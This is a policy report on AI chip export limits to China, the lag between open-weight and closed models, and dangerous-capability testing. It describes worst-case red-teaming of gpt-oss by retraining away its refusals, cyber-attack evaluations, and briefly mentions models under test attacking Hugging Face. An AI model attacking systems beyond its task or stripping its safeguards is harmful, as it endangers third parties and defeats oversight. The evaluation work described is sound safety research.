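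Huang's second principle is a relative threshold with two parts, one for quality and one for quantity. It would have allowed the H200 sales, and also sales of far more powerful chips as long as American buyers came first. It places no limit on what a Chinese buyer could eventually do with the chips. The argument about building on American technology is stronger, because the US has some leverage over a customer that depends on Nvidia's chips and software. But it assumes that Chinese companies will be free to buy and a temporary supply of chips will not help them build a replacement.

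### How many older chips equal a newer one

A limit on each chip does not limit the total processing power a buyer can get. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and an H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a buyer refused one B200 can get roughly the same processing power from 2.3 H200s. Using more chips takes more electricity, space and networking, and some of their capacity goes on moving data between them. But companies train large models on thousands of linked chips anyway. Goodman and colleagues worried in 1995 about this shift towards combining ordinary machines.

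The January rule is also meant to limit the total, by capping China's purchases of each chip at 50% of the number sold for use in the US. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so the cap would allow China up to 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Together, these chips would have roughly the processing power of 390,000 B200s, though none of them would be Blackwell chips.

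CNAS compared this with forecasts of Chinese production. In one forecast, a shortage of advanced memory would limit China to making 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In another, Huawei would make 600,000 of them, plus 100,000 of a newer model. The average of the two is equivalent to about 390,000 H200s, so American exports at the cap would have more than tripled China's new supply for the year. CNAS thought 890,000 H200-equivalents would be enough to train models at least as good as the American frontier models of early 2026. It acknowledged that Chinese output could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage.

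The cap is itself a relative threshold, set as a percentage of the number of the same chip that Americans have bought. American purchases of the H200 had almost stopped because customers had moved on to Blackwell, so the cap was close to a fixed number. If the government later applied the same percentage to Blackwell, each large American order would increase China's allowance. Each chip also gets its own allowance. CNAS estimates that if the administration licensed every chip the rule now covers, China could buy 2.3 million H200-equivalents, more than two and a half times as many as if it licensed only the two chips it had in mind.

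Exports at that scale would also compete with American orders. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use the same manufacturing process and packaging at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which supplied about 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. CNAS concluded that exporters could hardly show, as the rule requires, that sales to China would not delay American supply. The rule does not protect allied countries' supply.

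A better limit on performance per chip would not fix this, because it would not limit total performance. A government that cares about how large a model China can train has to directly limit either total performance or how the chips are used.

### A threshold pegged to Chinese production

In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, proposed basing export limits on the chips China can make. He argued against basing them on American products, whether by selling the "fourth best chip" or one half as good as the leader. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best it makes at commercial scale. Officials would update the threshold each year from an intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density,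 interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. A second limit would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, counting both domestic production and imports.

The chip threshold resembles the lower bound of the 1995 study. Both track what the other country can obtain anyway, on the reasoning that refusing to sell it achieves little. Both rise only when foreign production improves.

CNAS's conversions imply that a Huawei 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing power, or a TPP of about 12,000. Moolenaar did not define a marginal improvement, but a 10% margin would put his threshold at about 13,200, which would exclude the H200. Huawei's chips still gave some support to the claim that China already had something comparable, though Huawei could make them only in limited numbers. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection of at most 200,000 in 2025, while American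 companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips.

The two reference points diverge over time. Suppose each new American generation multiplies the best chip's TPP by 2.3, as the step from the H200 to the B200 did. China's best chip might stall at 12,000 or improve at the same rate. The table shows the highest TPP each rule would then allow.

| Rule | Now | After one more US generation | After two |
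|---|---|---|---|
| One generation behind the best US chip | 15,800 | 36,000 | 82,000 |
| 10% above China's best, if China stalls | 13,200 | 13,200 | 13,200 |
| 10% above China's best, if China keeps pace | 13,200 | 30,000 | 68,000 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |

If China keeps pace, the two relative rules set fairly similar limits. If China stalls, after two generations the rule based on American chips allows a chip six times as powerful as the rule based on Chinese chips does. The strongest argument for Moolenaar's version is that it avoids handing over improvements that China could not have made. The fixed limit becomes too strict if China keeps pace, because China's own chips reach about 27,000 after one generation and the US would be refusing to sell chips worse than those China already makes. The 1,500-Mtops limit was in the same position by 1995.

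Moolenaar's threshold depends on an annual estimate of foreign production, and an overestimate leads to sales that nobody can reverse. Developers who match their rivals face a similar risk. Huawei has a commercial reason to advertise impressive chips, which could make overestimates more likely. The threshold also has no upper bound, so if Chinese chips became good enough for some dangerous purpose, it would allow the US to sell slightly better ones.

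The 10% limit on total computing power is meant to prevent that kind of accumulation, which Moolenaar calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Whether it would have allowed any sales depends on how computing power is counted. Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, which CNAS uses, put 74.4% of the world's computing power in the US in early 2025, about 14% in China and 11.5% in other countries. China's share was therefore 19% of the American level, nearly twice the proposed limit. On those figures, Commerce would have had to refuse every licence until American capacity grew. Comparing only Huawei's annual output with American deployments gives less than 2%, which is under the limit.

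A fixed percentage also corresponds to a time lag, which depends on how fast American computing power grows. CNAS reports that it has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a country held to 10% has the computing power the US had about 25 months earlier, because log 10 ÷ log 3 is about 2.1 years. If American growth slowed to a doubling each year, the lag would be about 40 months. A fixed percentage therefore gives defenders the least time when progress is fastest, and at threefold growth it still allows China's total to triple every year. It limits China's computing power relative to the US, which is what Moolenaar wants, but it doesn't limit what China could do with the chips.

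### What reached China in 2026

The H200 policy was a poor test of either peg because Beijing restricted imports more tightly than Washington restricted exports. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). American licences allowed each company perhaps 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

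Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Even if each had obtained 10,000 chips, the total would have been about 12% of the 850,000 that CNAS estimated the cap allowed. According to Reuters, Beijing restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, which undermines the argument that sales would keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia. Because of Beijing's restrictions, the small deliveries also don't show that the American threshold was strict. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November equalled about 70% of the estimated cap, and Beijing could have admitted them at any time.

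Chips also reached China without licences. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Front companies can also defeat the controls. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC. The 1995 study's third premise, that governments can control who gets the hardware, is weaker for chips that fit in a suitcase than it was for a supercomputer that filled a room.

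Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. In his letter, Moolenaar called this a loophole and proposed applying the same technical threshold to rented chips as to exported ones. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to address it. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

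There is a case for treating rented chips more leniently than exported ones. Moolenaar's letter points out that a cloud provider can check its customers, log their work, block an attempt to train a frontier model and end the contract. But this only helps if the provider is willing to enforce the rules. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect that of Chinese cloud companies, which are required by Chinese law to assist the country's military and security services.

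By early December Congress was close to writing some of these controls into law. In July Senator Jim Banks had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other export-control bills to the final package. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, while the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips shipped abroad.

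The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that China needs to make its own advanced chips, and would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls. In the 1995 study's terms, the bill is meant to keep the lower bound from rising, which would keep a limit on chip exports useful for longer. GAO's 2002 findings suggest that its success will depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of this equipment.

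The proposed ban on Blackwell is absolute while it lasts, but it is based on a class of product and a fixed period rather than a specific danger. If the bill becomes law this winter, the minimum ban will end in mid-2028. By then Nvidia should be selling at least one newer generation, and an official who wants to approve Blackwell sales will be able to use the same argument the Trump administration used for the H200.

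## How quickly open-weight models catch up

In the lag model, one developer's restraint protects the public only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. In 2025 and 2026, that other developer has usually been a Chinese company releasing open weights, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) or Z.ai (the maker of GLM). Estimates of how far their best models trail the best closed models range from about two to ten months. Much of that variation comes from which test is used and how the estimate defines catching up, so a government that wrote "six months behind" into a regulation would also have to specify how to measure the lag.

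### Turning scores into months

Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given test score and an open-weight model first matching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. R1's lag was therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months, a figure that both Raschka and *How far behind are open models?* give.

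The lag in months measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level of the best open model, which is different from the gap in points between the best open and closed models on a given date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day without suddenly increasing the lag in months.

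The lag grows until the next strong open-weight release, so estimates also depend on when researchers measure it. If each new open-weight leader trails by three months on its release day and a new one appears every two months, the average lag is four months, because the average day falls one month after a release. Raschka and yaroslavvb report lags at release. Epoch AI's most recent general estimate averages over every day in a period, which tends to produce a longer lag.

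All of these figures give the age of the capabilities that open models have just matched. A regulator usually wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed capabilities, which nobody can observe until it happens. Averaging the lags only for recent closed models that have already been matched would give too short an answer, because it leaves out the ones that take longest to match. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this bias by dating each lag by the open model's arrival.

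### Three to ten months on general tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when open and closed models had reached each level of its general capability index since January 2023. Open models lagged by about three months on average (3.5 in the detailed analysis, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). They scored an average of 7 points lower, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's reasoning models surpassed both in September 2024.

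Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark results and recalculating every model's score, and it counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

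The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the method changed and the first figure has a wide interval around it. The choice between four months and six matters more. The 5% version is more cautious for a release rule because it assumes that a new model is about as capable as the data allow, whereas the strict version would let more models through.

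A small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months, because the frontier advances in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from early August until a model scoring 153 appears in mid-November. An open-weight model that scores 149.9 in mid-April trails by eight months, but one that scores 150.1 trails by five. Epoch AI cannot measure scores nearly that precisely. Its interval for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, ran from 148 to 159. A developer whose model scores close to such a step could therefore pass or fail a rule based on months of lag by chance.

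The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the nine benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

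CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the capabilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tasks together, then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The three were close on public mathematics and science questions but differed more on tests such as PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

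*How far behind are open models?* found a similar split. It set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. From about 110 crossings, it estimated that open models currently lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

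The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on public benchmark questions, or on very similar tasks, more than closed developers do. But other errors can make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower scores. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, reproduced some of DeepSeek's published scores, and still measured a lag of eight months. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, FrontierMath. Finally, benchmarks tend to include more closed models, which gives closed developers more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

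### GLM-5.2 measured six ways

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested the model within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

| Tester and test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Under 2 months |
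| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

A rule requiring a six-month lag would have blocked GLM-5.2 on the first four measures and allowed it on the last two. Z.ai's own figure is the hardest to accept. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, and CAISI judged it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

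AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

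AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

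AISI estimated from these results that the cyber lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the simulated networks less weight because it had fewer of them. The test also cannot show whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company.

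CAISI's figures put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's indices suggest the reverse. Barry measured a cyber lag of six to seven months in October, while the lag on the general index is four months. The two organisations used different tests, and the Epoch AI figures also cover different periods and models. A regulator therefore could not reliably calculate the cyber lag by adding a month or two to the general one.

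### Cyber capability after the spring jump

AISI's July estimate did not cover how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided early evidence the same month by testing Moonshot's newest model. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general capability when Moonshot released its weights. But on 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

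A general lag of three months was therefore a poor guide to one of the most dangerous skills in the test. The averages were not entirely reassuring either, because Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

By late September an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months earlier, the researchers' employer, Anthropic, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in stressing the danger of Z.ai's models, but Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag, six to seven months,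 is similar.

The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag on its release day was 64 days.

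Moonshot may have widened that difference on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Even if the cuts weakened the model's hacking skills, they did not keep it below the closed frontier of June. It is also unclear whether they caused the longer cyber lag, since Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its general score would suggest.

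These lags give defenders little time. If users take 63 days to install an update, as Landolt and colleagues assumed, a five-month lag leaves software makers about three months to find a flaw, write the patch and test it, provided they can use the frontier model from the first day.

### Long tasks, biology and home computers

An AI agent that can work unsupervised for many hours could carry out larger attacks, or more AI research, than one that needs frequent help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead makes them about 1.74 times as long as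 open models'. When the best closed model has a time horizon of twelve hours, the best open model has one of about seven.

In Mozilla's fit, open models' horizons also double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because a company that progresses partly by copying the leader has less to copy as it gets closer. The 4.4-month lag estimate is more useful than the extrapolation, though AISI's network tests suggest that the lag may be greater for long attacks.

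Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test of spatial reasoning in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

None of these studies measures how soon an open model can match a closed one at helping someone make a dangerous biological agent. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, but CAISI did not score whether the answers were right. On a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. Exam scores like these are weak evidence of how much practical help a model can give in a laboratory. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from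 its cyber results, so a government could not reliably apply the cyber lag to biology.

The lag before similarly capable models can run on consumer hardware also matters, because it limits how long hosting companies can help control dangerous uses. Leading open-weight models need expensive servers, and a hosting company can refuse a customer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Users can then run the model without anyone's permission, and hosting companies can no longer monitor what it does.

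### What the tests miss

These tests understate what a determined user could get from open models. AISI says it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An attacker can spend weeks on such adjustments for a single task, or train the model further.

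Testers also usually give each model the same number of tokens, although token prices differ enormously. One full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help a great deal with a step that the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

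Unreleased closed models, however, make the lag longer than most of the measurements show, because those start from a closed model's public release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It also estimates a gap of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Amazon Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5's public release, or 289 days (nine and a half months) after the estimated end of Mythos's training.

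Open developers also finish training before they publish, so the difference between what the two sides can build is smaller than that lag. Defenders' preparation time should be counted from when they first get access. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, so a lag counted from Fable 5's public release would leave out part of their head start.

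### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that open developers catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use different benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

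The pattern depends heavily on which models and benchmarks they chose. They count 8.5 months for o1-preview, while in Raschka's index the original R1 matched a closed model's score after 4.3 months. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. A fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving, and three eras would be too few to establish a trend in any case.

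*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed in June 2026 how misleading such a trend could be. A straight line fitted to open-weight models' shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index reached zero on 3 December. But when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and barely changed over the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another of the firm's indices.

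Other series show different trends. yaroslavvb's lags peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and then held steady. Most of the independent estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. None of the trends is steady enough to project forward, so a regulator would do better to remeasure the lag after each major release than to write a forecast into a rule.

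### Why followers catch up

Distillation is the most direct way to copy a capability. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a smaller Alibaba model on answers from its own R1 model and published the result. A developer can do the same with a rival's closed model, without knowing how the rival trained it, if it can buy access or get it under a disguised identity.

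Distillation can only pass on what appears in the stronger model's answers. If closed models refuse to write exploits, their answers contain few examples to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploits than at general tasks. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.3's exploit-building suggests that developers can give models this skill in other ways.

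Followers also learn from published research and from seeing what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, its product shows that the advance is possible, and competitors reconstruct the method. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think, which helps explain how DeepSeek could respond to o1-preview within months. Developers could publish less, but competitors would still see from their products that an advance was possible. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they start new companies. The founders of the French developer Mistral included former Meta researchers, and researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai.

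A follower can nearly match an earlier model with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.2, which scored 146.5 on Epoch's general index in December 2025. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 five months earlier, after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On these estimates, DeepSeek came within a point of Grok 4 with less than 1% of the computation. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, DeepSeek would have used less than 9%. This result illustrates the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described.

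Even so, followers need more chips each year. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train DeepSeek's main models rose about threefold between V3 in December 2024 and V4 Pro in April 2026. Developers also need chips for experiments and to serve customers. The November 2026 rule on rented chips could therefore slow Chinese developers without stopping them. If a shortage forced open developers to release a leading model every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

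Money may be a tighter constraint. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. Z.ai has relied on investors, who raised its market value from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but giving away a model's weights makes it harder to charge for the model, and investors could lose patience before its sales grow enough.

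Tighter controls on distillation or chips seem more likely to add months to the lag than to stop open-weight models from catching up, because training would still get cheaper and knowledge would still spread. Distillation complicates the lag model because it makes the second developer's lag, M, depend partly on the first developer. If the leader keeps a model private, imitators can't train on its outputs, and M gets longer. This effect seems modest, since an open-weight model could build exploits similar to Mythos Preview's within about five months even though Anthropic had restricted access. But imitators could still learn from GPT-5.5, which made a comparable jump and went on public sale the same month.

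## Tests of whether a model crosses a danger threshold

A lag in months shows how old an open model's abilities are, but not whether any of them is dangerous. Anyone applying an absolute threshold has to test each new model for dangerous abilities, usually shortly before launch.

### From a harm to a decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, starts from a harm, such as somebody making a known biological weapon, and sets a level of capability that would make the harm much more likely. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it.

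Developers can't test whether a model would help novices make a weapon by having them try, so they use stand-ins, such as asking the model to spot mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures and comparing its score with that of experienced biologists. A stand-in can miss a dangerous capability, so a cautious developer leaves a margin and acts once it can no longer rule the capability out. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results.

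Tests that use a stand-in for the real task are fairly good at showing that weak models are not dangerous, but much worse at establishing that a strong one is. A model that cannot get through a simple simulated network is very unlikely to break into a real one by itself, but a model that gets through the simulation might still fail against a company with alert staff.

The words "beyond what they could manage without it" also make the absolute threshold depend on a comparison. The threshold stays nearly fixed if the alternative to the model is a search engine, but it becomes effectively relative if the alternative includes every model already on the market.

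### The worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used both kinds of threshold before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

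To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, modified the model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost no requests, without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one version on specialist biology data with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

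For the absolute question, they compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the retrained model was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. For the relative question, they compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
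|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
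| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the weights. The comparison with o3 gave it reason to think that even a skilled attacker would fall short of the danger level. The release of GPT-5 two days later did not weaken that reason, because a better closed model does not bring gpt-oss any closer to High. The comparison with open models suggested that keeping gpt-oss private would have denied attackers very little. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, since nobody can repair an open model once it is out. But they cautioned that small gains from successive open releases could still add up to High or Critical. Conversely, if OpenAI had used only the absolute test, it could have published a model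 just below High that was far ahead of every open rival.

The retrained model was only slightly below the High threshold in biology. It matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only the month before. The retrained model was further below the threshold in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but would attract attention on a live network.

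The relative comparison was cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so they understated what an attacker could get out of its rivals and overstated gpt-oss's lead. Even so, many of the differences were only a few points, and the tests' margins of error were sometimes just as wide.

The study also shows that testing a model only as its developer publishes it can be misleading. On the long questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, because it had never refused those tasks. It failed at them mostly by mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and stopping too early. Developers were already working on those weaknesses for commercial reasons, so if a model looked safe because of them, its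 successors were unlikely to be as safe.

Wallace and colleagues had relatively little training data and used simple tools. An attacker with better tools, or with training techniques from 2026, might make the model more capable. A worst-case study therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and the developer has to guess how much higher it could be.

### Claude Opus 4 and Astra

In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had concluded that every earlier model was below the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards it required for models above the threshold, including filters for weapons-related requests and better protection against theft of the weights, and said it might relax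 them if further work showed that the model was below it.

Anthropic could take this middle course only because Opus 4 was a closed model.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, but Astra approached the higher level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if, given a general instruction, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking such systems.

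On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, based on experts' assessments and a few days of tests. It paused some work on Astra and began monitoring the model's actions wherever it ran as an agent, including during training. OpenAI gave a firm rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of 20 severe software flaws, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

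OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. The threshold had delayed the release by some weeks, although the company attributed part of the delay to an earlier incident in which other models under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The threshold also led OpenAI to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities at first to a small group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

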